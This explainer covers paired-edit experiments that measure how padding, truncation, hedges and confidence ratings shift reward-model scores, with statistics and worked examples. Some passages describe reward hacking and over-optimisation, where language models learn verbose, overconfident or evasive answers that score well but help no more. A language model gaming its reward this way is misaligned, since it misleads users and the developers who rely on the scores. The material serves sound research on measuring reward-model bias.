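# Paired-edit tests of how length and hedging affect reward-model scores

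## Reward models, length, hedging and the paired edit

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to choose among the language models' answers. Because the score stands in for human judgement, researchers want to know what affects it. They have paid much attention to the response's length and to cautious wording such as "I'm not sure, but". If a reward model raises scores for length alone, or lowers them for caution alone, a language model trained on those scores will drift towards long or overconfident answers.

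A paired-edit test measures how length or hedging affects a reward model's score. The experimenter changes the length or hedging of a response, tries to keep everything else the same, and compares the scores before and after.

### From comparisons to scores

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers start from comparisons. They collect two responses to the same prompt and record which one an annotator prefers. The preferred response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The annotator may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields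 36 chosen-and-rejected pairs.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added component. The model reads the prompt and response, and the added component turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) into one number.

Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows. Each response has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks response A over response B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is written as e raised to the power of the score r, that share becomes

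$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, their strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and A's share is 7.39 out of 10.11, or 73 per cent. A score gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap of three gives about 95 per cent.

During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen response. The loss is about 0.693 when the two responses have equal scores, and it approaches zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's (*OR Else*, 2026). In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

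The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and nobody can judge from a score of 2.0 alone whether a response is good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores until the example answers written by contractors averaged zero. A test of a reward model therefore has to compare scores, preferably for two responses to the same prompt.

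### How scores steer training and selection

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, repeating this over many batches. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimising hard against it tends to produce bad results. Lambert describes the typical pattern, called over-optimisation, in which the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. One of his examples is a model that learns to write verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well but are no more helpful than before.

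Best-of-N selection generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four responses score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the second one wins. If the third response were padded and the reward model gave it 0.3 extra for the added words, it would score 0.9 and win without any improvement in content. The third response would also win if the reward model deducted 0.3 from the second for a cautious phrase. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the winners, a procedure known as rejection sampling, and the model then picks up whatever biases affected the selection.

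Such tilts are plausible because long answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to someone who judges them quickly, as Lambert notes. A reward model trained on those judgements can learn to associate length with quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how responses then grow longer and scores rise during training, without any matching gain in helpfulness or accuracy.

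The expected direction of the effect is less obvious for hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, argue that low scores for cautious phrases teach language models to avoid expressing uncertainty. This is a problem for users, who in their experiments took an answer without any marker of confidence about as seriously as one that stated its certainty. But reward models can also favor hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward humility about knowledge, and they suspected that this was partly to blame because the reward model had learned to prefer evasive answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, guards against this by multiplying the reward by about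 0.905 for each cautious word beyond a set allowance, so that a model cannot earn a high score from its judge by hedging everything.

So the direction of the effect should be measured for each reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found sensitivity to both length and hedging in all five reward models they tested in *One Bias After Another*, though some scored long answers higher and others lower.

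### Length, padding, truncation, hedges and strengtheners

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" One answer is "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott." The length of a response is the number of words or tokens in it, so this answer is six words long.

Padding means adding words meant to add no information. "To answer the question, the capital of the country of Mauritania is the city called Nouakchott" has sixteen words but only the same single fact. Truncation means shortening a response by cutting text. Some experimenters cut mechanically, such as after a fixed number of words, and others remove only passages that repeat something. Cutting "To answer the question" from the padded sentence loses no information, but if the original answer had also mentioned that the city lies on the Atlantic coast, a mechanical cut after six words would remove that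 fact.

A hedge is a phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, as in "I'm not sure, but the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott." A strengthener increases that commitment, as in "I'm certain that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott." An answer with neither is a plain statement. Linguists use "hedge" in more than one way. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) traces the term to George Lakoff, who applied it to words that blur membership of a category. The paper separates approximators such as "about" or "kind of", which soften the content of a claim, from phrases such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. Work on reward models mostly concerns commitment, and some of it calls hedges "weakeners". A hedge can also be a single word in the middle of a sentence, such as "perhaps", "seems" or "might".

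Whether these features make an answer better or worse depends on the context. A complicated question may need a long answer, and a speaker who is unsure ought to say so. The tests are designed to detect changes in a reward model's score that are unrelated to whether the feature belongs in the answer.

### Why comparing long answers with short ones misleads

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a dataset is a simple way to look for a length effect, but it can give badly wrong answers, because the difference in averages also reflects other ways the responses differ. Long responses tend to cover more of the question and are more likely to have headings and lists, and their writers may have taken more care.

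Comparing the average scores of long and short responses can get the direction of length's effect wrong. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every relevant fact and deducts 0.01 for every word. In some dataset, the long responses average 200 words and five facts, and the short ones average 100 words and three facts. The long responses then average 5 − 2 = 3 points and the short ones 3 − 1 = 2. An analyst who compared these averages would conclude that the reward model favours length, even though each additional word lowers the score when the number of facts stays the same.

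Hedging raises the same problem, because people and language models hedge more when they are unsure, so hedged answers are more often wrong. In multiple-choice tests of language models by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 32 per cent of hedged answers were correct, against 53 per cent of answers with a strengthener. A reward model that scored only correctness would give the hedged answers lower scores on average, even if the hedges themselves had no effect on its scores.

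Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that the simple difference in averages does not isolate the effect of a feature, even with unlimited data, because the features are correlated in the population the data come from. An analyst could try to correct for completeness, care and formatting one by one, but that requires a list of everything else that affects the score and a way to measure each item, and nobody has such a list for written language.

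### The paired edit

The alternative is to hold the response fixed and change the one feature under study, which this kind of experiment treats as the target feature. The original and the altered version form a paired edit, and the reward model scores both under the same prompt. With the Mauritania question, and with scores invented for the purpose, a pair for length and a pair for hedging might look like this:

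| Version | Response | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott. | 6 | 2.0 |
| Padded | To answer the question, the capital of the country of Mauritania is the city called Nouakchott. | 16 | 2.4 |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott. | 10 | 1.2 |

The score shift is the score of the version with more of the target feature minus the score of the version with less. Here it is +0.4 for length and −0.8 for hedging. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the padded version would beat the original in about 60 per cent of comparisons, and the hedged version would beat it in about 31 per cent.

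Both versions answer the same question and name the same city, so the difficulty of the question and the correctness of the answer cannot explain the shift in score. Subtracting one score from the other also cancels the scale's arbitrary zero. With the made-up reward model that deducts 0.01 per word, padding a three-fact response from 100 words to 200 lowers its score from 2 to 1. The paired edit therefore gives a shift of −1, which has the right sign, whereas the comparison of averages showed a gain of one point.

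A single pair shows how a reward model reacts to one edit of one response. Researchers therefore repeat the edit over many prompts and average the changes in score, which under the right conditions estimates an average treatment effect. A hedging edit can be as simple as a fixed template. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer.

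These comparisons assume that the two versions differ only in the target feature, which no edit of real text quite achieves. The hedged answer about Mauritania is also four words longer than the original, so a reward model that penalized length would score it lower even if the hedge itself had no effect. The padded answer is clumsier than the original and conveys less information per word. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also correct typos or change the tone without being asked, as Reber and colleagues observe.

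Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) build pairs of this kind to test reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and one of their examples shows how lengthening a sentence can change more than its length. The original is a ten-word sentence on the benefits of regular exercise. The 41-word version adds jogging, cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. It also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification" and hedges by saying that people "may" see the benefits. If a reward model scored the two versions differently, the difference would combine the effects of the length, the new facts, the jargon and the hedge, which can't be separated using that pair alone.

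## What the shift in reward estimates

### Potential outcomes and average effects

A paired edit compares a response's score with the score the same response would get if it were longer or more hedged. Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers observe one outcome and have to infer the other. A reward model can score both versions of a response, but a dataset that contains a short answer seldom contains a long one that matches it in every other way, so the experimenter has to write the long one.

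Reber and colleagues express the comparison as follows. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be the response with the target feature and Y(0) the same response without it, alike in topic, style and everything else. Let R be the score. The average treatment effect is then

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where E stands for the average over a population of prompts and responses.

Some responses in the population have the feature to begin with and others lack it. Averaging over the first group alone gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over the second gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). For length, the ATT is the average score that long answers lose when the experimenter shortens them, and the ATU is the average score that short answers gain when the experimenter lengthens them. If p is the share of responses that already have the feature,

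$$\text{ATE} = p \cdot \text{ATT} + (1-p) \cdot \text{ATU}$$

Removing words and adding words can give very different estimates of the effect of length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each word up to 200 and nothing for further words. In some dataset, 70 per cent of the responses have 100 words and 30 per cent have 400. Adding 100 words to each short response raises its score by 1.0, while removing 100 words from each long one leaves its score unchanged. The average effect is therefore 1.0 for the short responses (the ATU), zero for the long ones (the ATT) and 0.7 for the whole dataset (the average treatment effect). If the proportions were reversed, the same reward model would have an average treatment effect of 0.3.

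Long answers tend to go with questions that need them, so cutting an explanation of inflation may lower the score more than padding the name of a capital city raises it. Reber and colleagues warn that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially and see no general reason to expect them to match. A developer needs the ATU to find out whether reinforcement learning is likely to pad short answers. The ATT is more useful for finding out whether the reward model will give lower scores to a model trained to be brief.

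### "Longer" covers many different edits

A cut can also remove content, while padding is meant to add none. Adding an example or a second explanation would change the word count too, but there is no reason to expect all of these edits to shift the reward score by the same amount per word.

The epidemiology paper *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) discusses consistency, a condition that must hold before anyone can read a number as a causal effect. Consistency ties the outcome observed under a treatment to the potential outcome defined for that treatment, so the treatment must be specific enough to have one. Hernán advises specifying it "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The paper's title refers to the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to drinking water. *Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019), a set of seminar slides, shows that "Does drinking water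 kill?" has no clear answer until the question is made more specific. An answerable version compares taking a single swallow from the Broad Street pump, within a stated period of about ten days and with no rehydration treatment afterwards, with drinking only from other pumps.

"Does making an answer longer raise its score?" is vague in the same way. A more precise question is whether a 100- to 200-word answer with a 50-word restatement of its own points appended scores higher than the unedited answer.

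The measured effect of length can depend heavily on what kind of text is added. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) reports an experiment that lengthened real responses with text from answers to unrelated prompts, repetition of the response's own content, or new and relevant material. The score was an automatic measure of how far a reply advances a conversation, not a reward model's score. Irrelevant and repeated text barely changed it, while new, relevant text raised it substantially more.

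In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) explain what such a figure means. Their main example is surgery by one of three surgeons. If the choice of surgeon makes no difference to the patient, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance, then "the effect of surgery" is a single quantity. Otherwise, the usual estimate is an average over the surgeons whom patients in the study would get. They call a treatment together with the rule that assigns its versions a "policy", and a claim that treatment beats control is always relative to the policy in force.

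Reber and colleagues told their rewriting model to make an answer longer and change nothing else. That instruction is a policy in this sense, because the model's habits determine what it adds. Suppose that repetition lowers a reward model's score by 0.1 and elaboration raises it by 0.3. A rewriter that repeats in three cases out of four and elaborates in the rest will produce an average shift of zero, while one that does the reverse will produce a shift of +0.2 with the same reward model.

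*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to handle variation in how a prompt for a language model is edited. An experimenter can narrow the edit until the remaining variation no longer matters, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or accept an average and say what it averages over. The first gives an exact answer about a very specific edit, such as adding one fixed sentence. For length, the second is more informative because the differences between repetition and elaboration are worth knowing. It also suits hedging, since "perhaps" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" may have different effects.

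Some theorists deny that a vague intervention leaves an effect undefined. In the structural causal model framework, as *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes it, causal relations exist independently of interventions, which are just a convenient way to investigate them. Lundberg presents the corresponding reply to the water example, which is that no vagueness is left if an analyst draws a correct causal diagram with the pump, the date and the rehydration treatment as separate variables. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone editing text, because Hernán would have the experimenter specify whether the new words repeat old points or add facts, and his critics would have the experimenter include repetition and added facts in the diagram.

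### Doses of length

Even when the added text is all of one kind, its length varies, and a test that only separates "long" from "short" mixes different lengths together. VanderWeele and Hernán consider a researcher who compares people who exercise for at least 30 minutes a day with people who exercise less. If the researcher has dealt with confounding, the comparison corresponds to a trial that assigns each person in the first group a duration drawn at random from those observed at or above the cutoff, and each person in the second group a duration drawn at random from those below it. A split at 200 words can be interpreted the same way. If the long answers average 250 words in one dataset and 900 in another, the two studies have tested different lengths under the same name.

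A dose-response design separates the amounts. The experimenter takes each response, appends 50, 100 and 200 words of one kind of text, and scores every version under the same prompt. Subtracting the original's score from each gives a shift at each dose, and averaging over responses gives a curve. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with another kind of text. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

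| Words added | Mean shift, restating the answer | Mean shift, new relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| 100 | +0.12 | +0.70 |
| 200 | −0.15 | +0.90 |

A reward model that responded only to word count would give the same figures in both columns. With these figures, a study using only 100-word restatements would show a small preference for length, while one using only 200-word restatements would show a small aversion to it.

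Another option is a threshold intervention, which VanderWeele and Hernán describe by drawing on a study of exercise and heart disease. In that study's hypothetical scenario, people who exercised for less than 30 minutes increased to exactly 30, and everyone else stayed the same. For text, this would mean padding every answer below 200 words to 200 and leaving the rest unchanged. That would estimate how a minimum length would change scores across a whole dataset.

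Asking a language model for answers of different lengths resembles a paired edit but estimates a different effect. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used prompts that requested concise, default or detailed responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median response length rose from 505.5 characters to 1,904.5. Across the two models in the test, the benchmark's score rose by an average of 0.0575 per 1,000 characters. Because the models wrote a new answer each time, a detailed answer can contain more evidence as well as more words. The paper therefore treats the slope as the combined effect of the instruction on length and content.

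### The slope of score on length

Much of the evidence about length comes from unedited responses. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each and found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward score. The reward model's top choice was the longest candidate for 30.8 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions, which may be right, but the correlation cannot establish it. A reward model that gave no weight to length but rewarded completeness could produce a correlation of 0.31, and so could one that strongly rewarded length, if the longer answers in the dataset were slightly worse.

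A little algebra shows what the slope from such data contains. Suppose the score is

$$R = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma Q + e$$

where L is the number of words and Q is quality, standing for everything else about a response that affects its score and varies with length. The remainder e is unrelated to length. The effect of one extra word at fixed quality is β. An analyst who regresses score on length alone gets the slope

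$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, R)}{\text{Var}(L)}$$

Substituting the first equation into the covariance gives Cov(L, R) = β Var(L) + γ Cov(L, Q). Dividing by Var(L) then gives

$$b = \beta + \gamma\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(L, Q)}{\text{Var}(L)}$$

Here δ is the amount by which quality rises per extra word in the data. Statisticians call the term γδ omitted-variable bias.

Suppose each word adds 0.002 to the score, each unit of quality adds 1 point, and quality rises by 0.004 units per word. The slope of score on length is then 0.002 + 1 × 0.004 = 0.006. An analyst who took this slope for the effect of length would predict that 100 words of padding add 0.6 to a score, when they add only 0.2. The other 0.4 comes from the better content that an answer 100 words longer usually has, which padding doesn't supply.

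The formula also explains the reversed sign in the earlier example, where the reward model deducts 0.01 points per word and adds one point per fact. There β is −0.01 and δ is 0.02 facts per word, so the slope is +0.01.

Since δ describes the dataset, the slope can change while the reward model stays the same. Reber and colleagues showed this with a sentiment classifier standing in for a reward model. They expected a film review's length to have little effect on its score. They resampled the reviews so that the share of positive ones that were long rose in steps from 50 to 100 per cent, with the opposite change among negative ones. The simple difference between the average scores of long and short reviews changed sharply with the mix.

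By the same equation, an edit that adds ΔL words and changes quality by ΔQ shifts the score by βΔL + γΔQ. The shift measures the effect of length alone only when ΔQ is zero. If 100 words of clumsy filler lower quality by 0.1 units in the example above, the shift will be 0.1 instead of 0.2. Control edits, which alter a response without changing its length, can help detect such changes in quality.

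The slope equals the paired effect per word when the score is linear in length, the edit does not change quality, and γδ is zero. The last condition holds if nothing else that affects the score varies with length in the data. An experimenter can arrange this by adding a random number of filler words to each response and regressing the score on the number added.

Without edits, an analyst would have to measure quality and include it in the regression. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, explain why this is hard. They distinguish a feature's isolated effect, which holds the distribution of the rest of the text fixed, from its natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the feature. To estimate the isolated effect from unedited text, the analyst needs a numerical summary of everything else in the text. A crude summary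 leaves out relevant information, which brings back the omitted-variable bias. A very detailed summary can nearly determine whether the feature is present, leaving few comparable texts that differ in it. Length is especially difficult because a complete description of a text fixes its length. A paired edit creates a comparable text, so the analyst doesn't have to find one.

### When the response is curved

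The algebra above assumed that every word has the same effect. If the effect depends on how long the response already is, ordinary regression still gives the slope of the best-fitting straight line. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) interprets this slope as a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of responses. The weights are proportional to the squared difference in length, so pairs that are far apart in length count most.

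The reward model that adds 0.01 per word up to 200 words and nothing afterwards gives scores of 1, 2 and 2 to three otherwise similar responses of 100, 200 and 600 words. The slopes between them are 0.01 for the two shortest, 0.002 for the shortest and longest, and zero for the two longest. The weights are 10,000, 250,000 and 160,000, so the weighted average is about 0.0014 per word. At that rate, 100 more words would add 0.14 to a score. In fact, they add 1.0 to the score of the shortest response and nothing to the other two.

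*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents an equivalent formula, which Yitzhaki published in 1996. The regression slope is a weighted average of the local slopes along the curve, with weights that are largest at the mean length and fall to zero at the shortest and longest lengths in the data. The three responses average 300 words, and the flat stretch between 200 and 600 words gets 86 per cent of the weight. Kunievsky also shows that the slope remains this kind of average after control variables are added if length varies linearly with the controls. Otherwise, the slope can have a further bias.

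Even when nothing confounds length, the slope depends on which lengths are common in the data. In a dose-response design, the experimenter chooses the lengths and can report the whole curve.

### Mean shift, standardized shift and preference rate

Different summaries of the score shifts from a set of paired edits can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that padding ten responses gives nine shifts of +0.2 and one of −3.0. The preference rate, the share of pairs in which the edited version scores higher, is 90 per cent, so by this measure the reward model favors padding. But the mean shift is (9 × 0.2 − 3.0)/10 = −0.12, so padding slightly lowers the score on average.

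A third way to summarise the shifts is to convert each one into the probability that the padded version would win, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then average the probabilities. A shift of +0.2 gives 55 per cent, and a shift of −3.0 gives about 5 per cent. The average over the ten pairs is 50 per cent.

Each of these summaries is correct. The preference rate suits a system that picks the higher-scoring of two versions, because the margin doesn't affect the choice. The mean is more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a large penalty can outweigh many small gains. In the example, a reader would also want to know what happened in the tenth pair. The padding may have introduced an error, or the reward model may penalize padding on one type of question.

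Preference rates also discard the size of a score change. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem with a similar measure, the share of cases in which a model changes its answer. If a model's probability of saying "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its answer stays the same and the measure misses the change. Likewise, a hedge that cuts every score by 0.01 and one that cuts every score by 3 both have a preference rate of zero.

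Averages can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypical ones about gender and profession. These tendencies cancelled out, producing overall bias scores near zero. Similarly, lengthening responses could raise scores on open-ended questions and lower them on factual ones, leaving a mean shift near zero. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for groups of prompts where they expect the effect to differ.

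Shifts are hard to compare across reward models because the models can score on different scales. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies every shift by ten but leaves every ranking unchanged. The scales of real models do differ this much. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, gave a reward model extra training on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labeled as better, and then tested it on 799 pairs of harmful and sound advice. The average gap in favor of the sound answer shrank from 37.06 points to 2.98, but the model still scored the sound answer higher in 90.5 per cent of pairs, down from 100 per cent. The raw gaps alone would suggest that the model had lost more than nine-tenths of its preference for sound advice.

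A standardized shift is the mean shift divided by a standard deviation, which cancels the units. Reber and colleagues report their effects this way, as Cohen's d. In Puri and Prakash's data, the standardized gap fell from about 2.8 to 1.3, a much smaller drop than in the raw gap, because the standard deviation of the gaps also fell, from 13.31 to 2.26. The result depends on which standard deviation the analyst uses. In the ten-pair example, the shifts have a standard deviation of about 1.0, which gives −0.12. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, dividing by that would give −0.06. The standard deviation of the original scores also depends on how varied the responses are, so a fair comparison between reward models needs the same responses for all of them.

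Ghazaryan and Dönmez use mean score gaps only within a single model. Across models they compare measures that stay the same when scores are rescaled, including the logarithm of the odds that one version beats the other. A preference rate of 50 per cent gives zero, and 90 per cent gives the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The log-odds solve the problem of scale but, like the preference rate, discard the size of each shift. Reporting the mean, the standardized shift and the preference rate together takes little extra work and would expose a case like the ten pairs above.

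### Intervals, and showing that an effect is negligible

Any of these summaries would come out differently with another sample of prompts. For the mean shift, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

where the d's are the n shifts and d̄ is their mean. With a large sample, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating it from the paired differences when two language models answer the same questions, and the reasoning carries over to two versions of a response. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.95. With 400 pairs the standard error is about 0.03. If the experimenter had scored 400 long responses and 400 unrelated short ones, it would be about 0.14,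 and a shift of 0.1 would be lost in the noise.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which fails if several come from the same prompt. For example, five padded versions of each of 100 responses make 500 pairs, but if shifts from the same response have a correlation of 0.5, those pairs are only as informative as about 167 independent ones. The formula then gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are too small by a similar amount, 40 to 60 per cent.

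That paper accounts for related items by resampling whole questions. For paired edits, this means drawing prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeping all the pairs for each prompt drawn, and recalculating the summary. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results forms the interval. The method works for preference rates and standardized shifts as well as means. Ghazaryan and Dönmez use 10,000 repetitions and resample together any comparisons built from the same sentence template.

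A confidence interval computed by resampling prompts leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the wording of the edit. If a study adds the same hedge to 5,000 answers, the interval can be very narrow, but it applies only to that hedge. Generalizing to hedging requires testing several phrases and showing how much the results vary between them.

Researchers often want to show that a reward model does not respond to length, for instance after training it not to. A confidence interval that includes zero is weak evidence for this. With 100 pairs, a mean shift of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.15 to +0.25. The true effect could be zero or large enough to change which answer scores higher.

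An equivalence test presumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the data, the experimenter sets a bound below which an effect would be too small to matter, say 0.1 in either direction. At the usual 5 per cent level, the effect counts as negligible if its 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within that bound. The study with 100 pairs fails this test. With 10,000 independent pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07, so the effect is distinguishable from zero but negligible by the chosen standard.

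The bound should be justified by how developers use the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a shift of 0.1 raises the predicted chance that a response is preferred over an equally scored one from 50 to 52.5 per cent. For best-of-N selection, the typical gap between the two highest-scoring candidates would be a better guide to setting the bound. A bound on the effect of length also has to specify how many words are added. An effect of 0.05 from 50 added words is within a bound of 0.1, but at the same rate per word, 500 added words would raise the score by 0.5.

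## Edits made by fixed rules: added hedges, padding and truncation

The simplest paired edits follow a fixed rule, such as putting "I'm not sure, but" before every answer or deleting the last two sentences. Anyone can reapply the rule and get the same text, without the unrequested changes that a rewriting model can introduce. A rule also removes most of the vagueness about what "longer" or "more hedged" means. But the edit isn't adapted to each response, so words that suit one answer can look odd in another.

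| Rule | What stays exactly the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Put a hedge before the answer | Every word of the answer | The opening, and the length by a few words |
| Append a confidence rating | Every word of the answer, including its opening | The ending |
| Repeat sentences from the answer | The facts in the answer | The text becomes repetitive |
| Add empty sentences, such as "This is an interesting topic" | The facts in the answer | Less of the text addresses the question |
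| Delete whole sentences | The wording of the sentences that remain | Facts can go missing, and a "therefore" can lose its premise |
| Cut after a set number of words | Everything before the cut | The text can stop mid-sentence and lose its conclusion |

Changing the end of a response may affect a reward model's score more than a human's judgment, because reward models usually compute the score at the last token. A hedge added at the start doesn't fit every response. "I'm not sure, but the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" is a normal sentence, but in "I'm not sure, but here are five tips for cleaning a car", it is unclear what the speaker is unsure about.

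### A hedge before the answer

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model was a version of DeBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards.

The researchers took their phrases from language-model output instead of inventing them. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts, most of which asked for an expression of certainty. They then read the answers and wrote search patterns to find such expressions, repeating the process six times until the patterns were more than 90 per cent accurate. This gave them 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges. They turned the most common ones into openings such as "I think it's" and "Perhaps it's", leaving out near-duplicates and numerical ratings. The reward-model test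 used 30 of these openings and 183 question-and-answer pairs, with questions of the form "What is the capital of X?"

| Type of response | Mean score | Difference from plain statement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 | −3.21 |
| With a hedge | −1.86 | −5.88 |

Putting a hedge in front of an answer lowers its score by 5.9 points, but a strengthener also lowers it by 3.2 points, even though it makes the answer sound more certain. More than half of the apparent hedging penalty therefore seems to come from putting any comment about confidence in front of the answer, and the hedge lowers the score by a further 2.7 points. The strengtheners serve as a partial control edit, without which an experimenter would attribute all 5.9 points to hedging.

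Strengtheners are only a partial control because they also change how certain the answer sounds. Let p be the number of points lost by adding any such opening, s the number gained by sounding certain, and h the number lost by hedging. The data give p − s = 3.21 and p + h = 5.88, so h + s = 2.67. If sounding certain has no effect, hedging lowers the score by 2.67 points. If sounding certain adds one point, hedging lowers the score by only 1.67, and if the reward model deducts a point for overclaiming, hedging lowers it by 3.67. A neutral opening such as "The answer to the question is" would help distinguish these cases.

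The hedges also tend to be longer than the strengtheners ("I'm not sure, maybe it's" against "I'm sure it's"), so the extra tokens could account for some of the 2.7 points. The paper gives "I think it's" as an example of a response without specifying whether the name of the capital followed, so the reward model may have been scoring unfinished sentences.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in the human preference data behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than texts with strengtheners. They preferred plain texts 9 per cent more often than texts with strengtheners.

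These figures compare different texts, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. People's preferences are also much weaker than the reward model's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 9 per cent difference in how often people choose two kinds of text corresponds to a score gap of well under half a point, while the reward model's gap was 5.9. One possible reason for the difference is that a hedge in the training data was often a single phrase in a long text, whereas in the test it made up most of the response.

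The result is for one reward model from 2023. Fein and colleagues have since tested a similar template on newer models, using answers known to be correct or incorrect.

### A confidence rating after the answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. They appended "Confidence:" and a random whole number to each response, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high. They also added an instruction to the prompt asking for a rating on this scale, to give the reward model some context for the number.

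They made four comparisons:

- the chosen response with a high rating against the same response with a low rating
- the rejected response with a high rating against the same response with a low rating
- the chosen response with a low rating against the rejected response with a high one
- the original chosen and rejected responses, without ratings

The two main models tested were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with direct preference optimisation. This method trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model's probabilities imply a score for each response.

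When two copies of a response differed only in their rating, both models consistently favoured the copy with the high rating, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected the response. When the chosen response had the low rating and the rejected one the high rating, the models preferred the rejected response substantially more often than they did without ratings. Leng and colleagues found the same tendency in the other reward models they tested, though its strength varied.

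The comparison between high and low ratings is better controlled than the one between hedged and plain answers about capitals. Both versions have the same wording and format and almost exactly the same length, so an odd ending or extra words cannot explain why one wins. The design does not measure how much a rating lowers the score compared with no rating. Leng and colleagues also counted wins without measuring how much the scores shifted.

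A number in a template is also quite different from a cautious phrase in a sentence. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction to give a rating, the reward models still gave higher scores to responses with high numbers, but the effect was weaker, so part of it depends on the prompt. Hedges in prose may likewise lower scores less when the user has asked how sure the model is.

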